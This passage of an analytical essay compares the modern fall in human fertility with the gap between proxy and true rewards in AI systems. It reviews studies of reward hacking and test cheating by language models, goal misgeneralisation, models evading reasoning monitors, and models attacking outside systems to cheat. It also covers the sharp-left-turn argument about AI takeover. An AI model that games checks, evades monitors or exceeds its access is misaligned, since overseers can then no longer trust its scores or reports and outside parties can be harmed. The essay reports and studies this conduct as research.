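The example shows that a correlation between parents' and children's family sizes does not guarantee population growth, but only narrowly, because the population would grow if 82% of the high-fertility daughters kept to large families instead of 80%. A group with much larger families would grow even if most daughters left it. At modern death rates, six births per woman means about 2.9 surviving daughters, so the group grows as long as more than about 35% of them have as many children as their mothers did.

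The stronger part of the reply is that births are falling within high-fertility groups too. Arenberg and colleagues used surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, with nearly 45% of the world's people, to compare the number of children that women in successive birth cohorts had by age 30. The number fell in all but two countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than non-religious women, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups from the 1940s birth cohorts to the 1970s cohorts. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

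Selection can continue throughout such a decline. *Economic dynamics with differential fertility* (2025) shows mathematically that if fertility falls by the same proportion in every group, each group's share of the next generation is the same as it would have been without the fall. The population keeps shifting towards the high-fertility groups while average fertility falls. If even the highest-fertility group drops below replacement, the whole population will eventually shrink.

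This evidence does not rule out a small group that keeps both its members and its large families for centuries. In Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), Dean Spears, one of Arenberg's co-authors, accepts that this is mathematically possible but finds it implausible. He cites the French Catholics of Quebec, who had some of the highest birth rates anywhere in the twentieth century and then stopped having large families.

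### New lifestyles against selection

A low-fertility way of life can spread between friends and colleagues within a few years, but natural selection is slower because children must first grow up. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled both processes. People in their model inherit preferences from their parents but can copy a lifestyle from anyone. According to Colleran, 80% of the population starts with a preference for low fertility but can't act on it yet because there is no low-fertility lifestyle to copy. When one appears, it spreads quickly and births fall. The people who still prefer large families then have more children, who inherit that preference, and fertility recovers.

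In a second version, people can have several preferences and new lifestyles keep arriving. Some children of large families are drawn to a new low-fertility lifestyle even though earlier ones did not appeal to them, so low fertility can last. The outcome depends on how often such lifestyles appear. Colleran also describes a model by Kendal and colleagues in which a preference for small families spreads despite strong selection against it, if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to a high-fertility norm.

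Collins and Page reasonably answer that the growing part of the population consists of people who kept having children despite contraception, careers and higher incomes. A new lifestyle would have to differ in kind from the ones these people have already resisted to lower their birth rate. Collins and Page suggest one possibility, virtual reality attractive enough to change how people interact. Nobody has a good way to forecast how often such lifestyles will appear.

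The age at which women first give birth shows that social change can outweigh selection. Tropf and colleagues found that genetic tendencies towards an earlier first birth were associated with having more children (age at first birth and number of children had a genetic correlation of −0.62). Selection therefore favoured starting earlier, but European women started later over the same period. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection for early births was strongest among the least educated women, so the strength of selection also depends on social conditions.

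### Could selection make the decline worse?

Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, predict that fertility will keep falling rather than rebound. They argue that birth control has reduced the heritability of family size to almost nothing, because most couples have one or two children whether or not they could easily have more. Infertility treatment also lets people pass on genes that make conception difficult. In their model, the share of couples who are biologically unable to have children rises from about 5% in 1900 to 35% in the next century and 100% by around 2300.

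It is plausible that selection has relaxed, but not that childlessness rises as fast as the model predicts. The model adds k√(μ/s) to childlessness each generation, where k is the number of genes involved, μ the mutation rate and s the strength of selection. In standard genetics, √(μ/s) is the frequency of a harmful recessive variant when mutation and selection balance, not an amount to add each generation. Without selection, new mutations would raise that frequency by only about μ each generation, which Henneberg and Rühli set at one in 100,000.

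Their claim of near-zero heritability also conflicts with most twin and DNA estimates. For infertility itself, *Genome-wide analyses identify 25 infertility loci and relationships with reproductive traits* estimates DNA-based heritability at below 10% for every type studied. Infertility could still rise slowly over many generations, and treatment could offset some of that rise.

### The two clocks

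In recent transitions, the birth rate halved in roughly 40 to 46 years, or about one and a half generations. The next table shows how long selection would take to raise fertility from 1.4 births per woman to the replacement level of 2.1 if nothing else changed. It uses 30-year generations and, except in the first and last rows, a selection differential of 0.7.

| Assumption | Rise per generation | Generations needed | Years |
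|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and Page's model | 0.30 | 2.3 | 70 |
| Heritability 0.3 | 0.21 | 3.3 | 100 |
| Heritability 0.2 | 0.14 | 5 | 150 |
| Heritability 0.1 | 0.07 | 10 | 300 |
| Vogl's 4% per generation | 0.06 at first | 10 | 310 |

These times cover only a return to replacement fertility. Getting back to five births per woman would take 12 generations even in Collins and Page's model. Selection is this slow because it works once per human generation, a limit that developers retraining an AI system don't face.

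Even a small continuing decline can cancel the rise in fertility from natural selection. A rise of 0.3 births per woman per generation is 0.01 a year, and fertility in Finland, Sweden and Chile has recently been falling four to five times as fast. *American Fertility Still Runs in Families* makes a similar comparison for the United States, where four years of cultural change more than offset the effect of growing up with one more sibling.

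The historical record is still too limited to show whether selection will eventually reverse the decline. Spears notes that lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 per woman in 26 countries and have not returned to two in any of them. This is good evidence against a quick recovery, but at the rates in the table, selection would in most cases have needed more time than these countries have had. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) is also limited by the record. Its models, trained on past changes in fertility, predict a modest recovery from the very lowest rates by 2038 and further decline from moderately low ones. The predicted recovery is based on few historical cases, and fertility has, on average, kept falling in populations that reached very low rates more recently.

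## Measuring the gap between proxy and target in AI systems

AI researchers can train the same system many times and change one condition in each run, whereas nobody can rerun the twentieth century without the pill to see what would have happened to fertility. The researchers also know what they wanted the system to do, so they can compare its behaviour with that goal.

The proxy reward is the score that training increases, and the true reward is a separate measure of what the developers wanted. For a system that writes software, the proxy reward might be the share of automated tests its code passes, and the true reward might be whether the code does what the customer asked for. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward without doing the intended task.

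An experimenter can vary training pressure (how hard training pushes the system towards a high proxy reward), capability, and options (the actions open to the system after training). Experiments that vary options are the closest match to the fall in births, because contraception reached people whose drives had already evolved.

In people, the gap is between what selection rewarded and what they came to want. Most measurements of AI systems concern a different gap, between the score a system was trained on and what its developers intended. A system can be very good at getting that score and still be useless to its developers.

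### Training pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as training pressure grows. They used versions of GPT-3, which are far weaker than current language models, but researchers still use the paper's curves.

Gao and colleagues needed more human judgements than they could afford to collect, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. For each pair of answers, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as the preferred answer. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels, and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy reward. They then optimised a language model for high proxy scores and used the gold model to check whether its answers were really improving.

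They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They measured how far either method had moved the model's answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the answers are distributed exactly as they were at the start. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true reward R, counted from a starting value of zero, follows

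- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how strongly further pressure reduces them. Both constants have to be fitted to the data, and they differ between the two methods.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1.

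| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α ÷ 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | α² ÷ 4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it takes about 1,400 answers per question to reach the peak. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. With these made-up values, best-of-n could lose some of the gain but would hardly ever lose all of it.

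Reinforcement learning can go much further. Gao and colleagues found that, with no penalty to limit it, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is roughly proportional to the number of steps. If the curve holds that far, a run 2.7 times as long as the best one will do no better on the target than the model it started from, even though its proxy score is still rising.

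Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then successfully predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has a true score 1 point above average, on average. Half of the apparent gain is real, so further optimization always helps a little. For the true reward to fall, the proxy has to be wrong about answers unlike any it learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may give high scores for length, and a language model optimized hard enough against it will write answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues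 think this sort of failure is mainly responsible for the fall, which makes it similar to the human taste for sugar.

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in true reward and weaker declines afterwards. The size of the language model being optimized mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. This compares only two sizes, so it is weak evidence that capability makes no difference.

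Developers can also stop along the way, collect fresh judgements and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated what should happen if they do this k times, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Setting the slope to zero again shows that the peak is k times as far out and k times as high. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and they expect it to fail when k gets large.

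Later work supports the general shape. Some newer methods train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's choices between answers standing in for the true reward. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fits about equally well, so the rise and fall seem better established than the exact formula.

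Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much pressure a given amount of data can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Training on M comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most K, can then raise the average true reward by no more than

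σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K is the larger of the two, extra pressure cannot raise this ceiling and only more data can. If p is 1%, then 600 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 2.6, and 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7. So 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 84%.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues over the same range of M, the peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward models, a curve in log M fitted about as well. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They leave tests with human preferences and real training for later.

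Gao and colleagues' measurements have the same weakness, because a gold model cannot show what happens when people approve of answers that merely look good. They also warned that the curves might not hold for systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They judged their own models too weak to do this, but current models are not. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The experiment put what users wanted in conflict with what the grading program would reward, and o3 increasingly did what the program would reward as training went on.

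### Sudden falls as agents become more able

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game). They varied capability by training agents of very different sizes on each proxy. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents got larger, and for four of those five it fell abruptly at some threshold size.

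In one traffic task, an agent controls a few of the cars trying to merge onto a highway. It is meant to keep journeys short, but its proxy reward is average speed. Small agents learned to merge while slowing the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to keep their cars stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway and no longer had to make room. It also raised the average journey time, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

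A researcher who had tested only small agents would have seen no sign of this, just as there was no sign in British birth rates before 1880 of the later fall. A high correlation between the proxy and true rewards was not much of a safeguard either, because the two were still positively correlated in most of the cases where the true reward fell, even for fully trained agents.

The count of five depends partly on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the pandemic task, the larger agents brought in restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They did worse only because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a problem. In the insulin task, larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward measured the cost to a poorer patient. Many people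 would prefer what the larger agents did. Pan and colleagues also picked the proxies because they were flawed, so five out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary proxies fail.

Extra ability sometimes increased the true reward. When the proxy in the Atari game rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points (the true reward).

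Gao and colleagues saw almost no effect of size, plausibly because both of their language models could already write all the kinds of answer that fooled the proxy. Pan and colleagues' small agents, in contrast, never found the strategy of blocking the ramp. If that's right, capability matters mostly when it makes a new strategy available, so it is hard to separate capability from options. For example, a person who learns how contraception works gains an option even if the shops sell nothing new.

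Pan and colleagues also tested other kinds of capability. In the traffic task, agents that could control their cars more finely got about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In the Atari game, with a different proxy, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. This last test varied training pressure, and Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in language models.

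### Comparing successive language models

The closest AI equivalent of a series of birth rates would be the rate of reward hacking by successive models on one unchanged test. The published figures are much patchier than that.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported a clear case of the problem in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or at least 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 did it in every run. METR had the impression that o3 did this substantially more often than earlier models, but it had not measured the overall frequency for each model.

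At least some of these cases were not misunderstandings. In one, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. METR gave no percentage, but the effect on its main measurement, the model's time horizon, shows how large the gap was. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model is estimated to complete half the time.

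| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

Counting the cheating as success multiplies the estimate by at least 24. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but they show how much a score can differ from what it is supposed to measure, much as births per woman can be a misleading measure of how many children survive.

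Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating in *ImpossibleBench* without having to judge each case. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions and told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed had cheated. They ran eight models on two sets of these tasks, one of short self-contained problems and the other of repairs to large software projects.

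On the large projects, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest of the eight at the original tasks, passed 76% of the impossible versions in which a single expected answer was wrong. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a developer's more capable models don't always cheat more.

The type of task mattered at least as much as the model. On the short problems, with the same kind of alteration, GPT-5 cheated in only 2.9% of cases. Figures from different tests therefore cannot be strung together into a trend, as a few of them show:

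| Model | Task | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | METR's broad software tasks | 0.7% of runs |
| GPT-5 | ImpossibleBench, short problems | 2.9% of tasks |
| GPT-5 | ImpossibleBench, large projects | 76% of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of a METR task set (Rogero) | about 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro, audited by Cursor (Rogero) | 63% of successful solutions |

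The last figure counts solutions that the model looked up instead of working out, and the auditor was another AI model.

Studies that compare models on the same test disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On the SpecBench benchmark, more capable models hacked their reward less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, it reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability rose. AISI's explanation is that a model's training affects its cheating a good deal. I find this convincing because it would account for the differences between developers in both ImpossibleBench and Cursor's audit.

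Developers' own reports contain the clearest falls. OpenAI reports that in one test, GPT-6 Astra went beyond the target it was authorised to act on in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the next pair of models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduce these omissions.

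Over a few months in 2026, capability rose and detected misbehaviour mostly fell. Anyone who expects reward hacking to grow steadily with capability has to explain why.

One possible explanation is that the models have become better at not getting caught. METR raised this possibility before the newer models came out, when it took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved and warned that a sharp fall in such behavior in later models could be a bad sign. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) offers some evidence for this worry. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had found a similar ability in GPT-6 Astra, though largely in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

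The fall may still be real. Training a model to follow restrictions should make it follow them more often, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to want that. But asking the models won't settle the question, because AISI found that they did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Tests like ImpossibleBench are better evidence because they depend less on a monitor detecting cheating, although a model that recognises the test could still behave better than usual.

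### New options and unfamiliar settings

In all the comparisons between models, training and capability change together. To isolate the effect of new options, researchers take a trained system and change only its surroundings.

Langosco and colleagues measured the gap between proxy and target in game-playing agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In CoinRun, their best-known example, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still ran skilfully past the obstacles to the right-hand end, and often ignored the coin. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When there were plenty of keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

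The reward in these experiments was correct, but the agents had learned to pursue something that correlated with it in training. The same kind of gap exists between human drives and fitness. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) defines it as a case where an agent that earned a high reward in training earns a low one in a new setting, but still acts capably, as if it were pursuing some other goal. It requires a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training, and training conditions too uniform to separate the two.

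The word "capably" matters because it excludes an agent that fails to cope with a new level, such as one that falls into the first pit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that the two failures call for different remedies. A better understanding of its surroundings will help an agent that plans badly, but it can make the outcome worse if the agent plans well towards the wrong goal.

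Langosco and colleagues reduced the problem by making training more varied. But variety helps only if the cases where the proxy and target differ have enough effect on the reward. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of every 1,000. An agent that always runs to the right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training on that average provides only a weak signal to correct it.

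*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different training objective, which is to make the largest regret in any level as small as possible. Regret is the difference between the best result possible in a level and the result the agent gets, so it works like the attainable baseline for fitness. Under this objective, the rare level with the misplaced coin counts most. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the best policy. However, somebody has to include the unusual level among the possible ones, and a designer who had never thought of contraception could not have done so.

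The same failure occurs outside games. Rogero describes AI systems that learned to detect pneumonia from chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more cases. The systems did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

Among experiments on language models, those by Zhong and colleagues are the closest parallel to giving people contraceptives or taking them away. They kept the models and tasks the same and changed what the models could do. When the models could not see the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the original, solvable tasks also got worse. When the models could read the tests but not change them, performance recovered and some of the cheating came back. Read-only access worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by changing the tests, and less well on models with other ways to cheat.

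Adding an option could also reduce cheating, much as fertility treatment helps some people have children. When the models could declare a task faulty and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on one version of the large projects fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Instructions had an equally large effect in one study and almost none in another. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on one set of short problems from 92% to 1% by rewording the prompt. METR also varied the prompt for o3 on a research task, running each version 20 times. o3 planned to hack its reward in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat and 70% when told not to reward hack. With so few runs, those differences could easily be chance. The wordings may explain why the two studies differed. METR's short prompts only forbade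 cheating, whereas the strictest prompt in ImpossibleBench gave the model an alternative, which was to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests. The tasks also differed, since METR's could be solved honestly.

METR's two sets of tasks allow a rougher comparison of options. On RE-Bench, where o3 hacked its reward much more often, it could see the whole scoring program. METR thinks this made the program easier to get around and may also have made o3 more likely to think of doing so. RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so the factor of 43 does not isolate the effect of the extra access.

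None of these experiments shows a delay like the decades it took for births to fall. The models used the opportunity in the first runs that offered it, but it may not have been new to them. METR's tests give a model no reward for its score, and METR takes the cheating as a sign that similar behaviour had earned a reward in training. This seriously limits what a forecaster can conclude, because a model can repeat a practised habit at once but might take longer to adopt a truly new option, or never adopt it.

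Closing off an option does not always help. Rogero's review describes models that looked for another route when developers blocked the one they were using. In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of several other organisations, apparently to cheat on tests.

### When reward hacking changes other behaviour

A model that cheats on a programming test may just have found an easier way to get a high score, without any change in its goals. A change in goals, called value drift, should also show up in situations where cheating on tests brings no benefit.

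*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by Anthropic, examined models that learned to hack their reward in training. According to Rogero's summary, these models also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, none of which was the shortcut they had been rewarded for. This suggests that training did more than teach the models to cheat on tests, although we cannot tell from their behaviour alone exactly what changed.

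Anthropic then tried to remove the misbehaviour with further training on human feedback. The misbehaviour stopped in casual chats but continued in more complex tasks, so a developer who had checked only the chats would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Anthropic got better results by telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. The models could still hack their reward, but they were now following instructions when they did, and this was less likely to lead to wider misbehaviour. Nobody understands well why this works, and later research has found gaps in the method. If the result holds up, two models could hack their reward equally often in training and behave quite differently afterwards, so the rate of reward hacking alone would be a poor measure of value drift.

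## Judging how far the human case applies to AI

Experiments can directly measure the gap between proxy and target in AI systems. The usual reason for also using the human case is that forecasters worry about a change in capability and circumstances much larger than any in the experiments, and humans have been through such a change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this argument its best-known form in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), developed it further. In numbered form, it runs as follows:

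1. Natural selection shaped human drives but never gave people a wish for fitness itself.
2. While people had few options, following those drives led to high fitness.
3. New options broke that link, late in human history and very quickly.
4. AI training resembles natural selection in the way that matters. It rewards good behaviour in a limited range of situations, and this does not settle what a system will pursue outside them.
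5. A rise in an AI system's capability may therefore break a link between its goals and its developers' aims that had looked sound.

Capability matters here because, as Yudkowsky notes, a more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked, even if nothing around it has changed. Soares calls it a "sharp left turn" when a system starts to work well in areas far from its training but its good behaviour does not carry over.

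Both writers also explain why skills should carry over better than goals. Suppose an AI system believes that a bridge can hold ten tonnes when it can only hold five. Sooner or later a bridge falls down, and training corrects the belief. Now suppose the system wants its users' approval, when the developers wanted it to help those users. As long as users approve of the helpful answers, both goals lead to the same behaviour and training has nothing to correct. Soares adds that a system can learn the same lessons about how to think well from many different tasks, but those lessons don't determine which goals it will use that thinking to pursue.

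Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the analogy in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Lawfare, the book argues that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, and that companies will struggle to control what it wants, much as evolution left people craving ice cream and Doritos. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* describes another of the book's examples, the sweetener sucralose, which satisfies a taste for energy-rich food without providing energy. Many people choose sucralose because they already eat too much, which weakens the example. The reviewer suspects that the analogy obscures more than it reveals. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* finds little justification for the book's central claim that AI systems will end up badly misaligned however people train them.

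### Whether selection had a target to miss

Kaj Sotala disputes the premise that fitness is the target of selection, arguing that it measures how strongly selection favours a trait. A breeder who keeps only the palest moths is selecting for paleness, even though the genes for pale wings will have high fitness. Unlike the breeder, natural selection favours different traits as conditions change. It favoured dark moths in England's sooty industrial towns and pale ones again when the air cleared.

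Sotala concludes that we should ask whether people still have the particular traits that selection favoured, and mostly they do. They still want sex, food and respect, and they look after their children. The wish for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby dies if nobody wants to care for it, and some foraging peoples limited their families by infanticide long before modern contraception. So an AI system trained to care about people might keep that trait as reliably as humans have kept parental love.

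In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) accepts that the drives are still there but doubts that this is much comfort, because anyone who had designed them for life in Africa 100,000 years ago would be surprised by the results. Some people now satisfy the liking for novelty that once led people to explore the next valley by staying indoors and playing video games. People also alter drives they find inconvenient, for example by taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger.

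*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also objects that evolution has no goals, but allows that the argument can be restated with an imaginary score in place of a goal. The restated version is enough for a forecaster, because behaviour can be measured against fitness whether or not anything was aiming at it, and AI developers do have aims that a system can fail to meet. Sotala's objection still holds in one respect, which is that some drives are closer than others to what selection rewarded. A drive to care for one's children is much closer than a taste for sugar, and it has remained a better proxy. The forecast for an AI system should therefore depend on how directly its training rewards what the developers want.

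The claim that drives once served fitness is the least disputed part of the argument. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a good account of how they came to do so, describing evolved values as stand-ins for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. These stand-ins make mistakes, but selection removes organisms that make the same mistake too often, and over time it adds further checks. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and foresight lets it avoid the bush altogether. This suggests that the human proxies worked well because selection had a very long time to correct them, and that they are least reliable where a new option has arrived too quickly for selection to do so.

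### Human numbers as a sign of success

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks the human case is an example of successful alignment. Humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. The feared outcome was that a species would become too clever to reproduce, and so die out. Cannell points out that nobody has found the ruins of an earlier intelligent species to which this happened. That is weak evidence, because intelligence like ours may never have evolved before.

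In the comments on Cannell's essay, critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations, so a gene can spread even if the population shrinks. Suppose 100 animals carry a gene and 100 do not. The gene makes its carriers better at taking food from others, but the fighting wastes food, so carriers leave 0.99 offspring each on average and the others leave 0.90. The next generation has 99 carriers and 90 non-carriers. The gene's share has risen from 50% to 52.4%, although the population has fallen from 200 to 189.

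Another commenter objected that this measure gives absurd results, since a gene that cut a species from a million animals to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. This is a fair objection to judging how well a species is doing by relative frequency. Cannell replied that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable one. But population size mostly reflects past births and falling death rates, so it is weak evidence about present behaviour.

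Cannell is more convincing about the size of the failure. The most alarming version of the AI argument requires a system whose behaviour ends up almost worthless by its developers' standards. Humans have not failed nearly that badly at reproducing. A couple who raise two children when they could have raised six still achieve a third of what was possible. dynomight similarly points out that one could imagine a world in which birth control ended births altogether.

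In another 2022 essay, "Humans aren't fitness maximizers", Soares separated two claims that are often confused in this debate. The first is that people do not try to maximise their fitness, which is hard to deny. Hardly anyone would give up their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a more efficient way of choosing where to live. The second is that a future run by AI systems would go badly if those systems valued human good only as much as people value fitness. Soares supports the second claim by arguing that parents love their children, not their children's genomes. If children could somehow live without DNA, their parents would love them just as much, and genetic fitness would fall to nothing. Love for children and genetic fitness still go together fairly closely because no option yet separates them completely.

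This warning about future options is reasonable, but it goes beyond the evidence. Birth statistics show a partial divergence that is still growing in most countries, and we can't tell from them where it will end. They support only the weak form of the argument, which Sotala accepts, that behaviour may move some unknown distance from the target. Sotala rejects the strong form, that the human record shows the distance will be catastrophic.

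### Was the break late and fast?

Yudkowsky argues that farming, which began roughly 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, did not break the link between behaviour and fitness. In his account, the link broke later, when people acquired a lot of new technology, including contraception, in a burst much faster than natural selection. They also began to reflect on themselves more, and culture shaped them more strongly. Many of the assumptions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness then failed together. Yudkowsky similarly expects many problems to appear in AI at about the same time, after a sharp gain in capability.

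The break certainly came late, within roughly the last 2% of the time since farming began if we date it from the fall in French births in the 1820s or earlier. This supports an important part of the argument, because someone who had watched the link survive farming, cities and writing would have had thousands of years of evidence that it was sound, and would have been wrong to expect it to last.

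The fall in fertility was also fast compared with natural selection. Britain's birth rate fell by 20 per 1,000 people in about two generations, whereas selection would probably need three to ten generations to bring very low fertility back to replacement level.

The idea of a single burst fits the record less well. Fertility began to fall about 170 years earlier in France than in Ethiopia, though people in both countries have much the same evolved drives. In Britain, a gap between actual and attainable fitness opened about 90 years before births began to fall. Different drives also went wrong at different times. Overeating became a mass problem in rich countries only in the later twentieth century, decades after births there had begun to fall.

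Contraceptive technology did not determine when fertility fell in several of the best-documented cases. French couples used old methods to have fewer children, and English births began to fall after a public argument about whether couples were allowed to limit them. Cannell notes that forerunners of the condom are at least 5,000 years old. Yudkowsky's remark about culture therefore fits the record better than the example of contraception does. It would be more accurate to say that the link between human goals and reproduction broke in one society after another, each time quickly compared with the pace of natural selection, and often when people found a reason or permission to use methods they already had.

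The staggered dates give little support to the idea that many safeguards will fail at once, but they do support the worry that an option can go unused for a long time and then have a large effect. A change can also be very fast compared with natural selection and still leave people plenty of time to react. British officials, for example, could watch the birth rate fall for more than fifty years. For AI, the important comparison is between how fast a proxy goal diverges from its target and how fast developers can notice and correct the divergence.

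### Whether training resembles selection

The strongest objections concern the comparison between natural selection and AI training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that evolution works on two levels. Selection adjusts genomes, and each genome builds a brain that learns over a lifetime from its own rewards and mistakes. When the animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and selection makes one small change to the genes of the next generation.

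Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that selection takes. Once humans could pass knowledge on through culture, some of that learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 was passed on, culture would move about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, human abilities rose sharply because people could keep some of the learning that had previously been lost with each generation.

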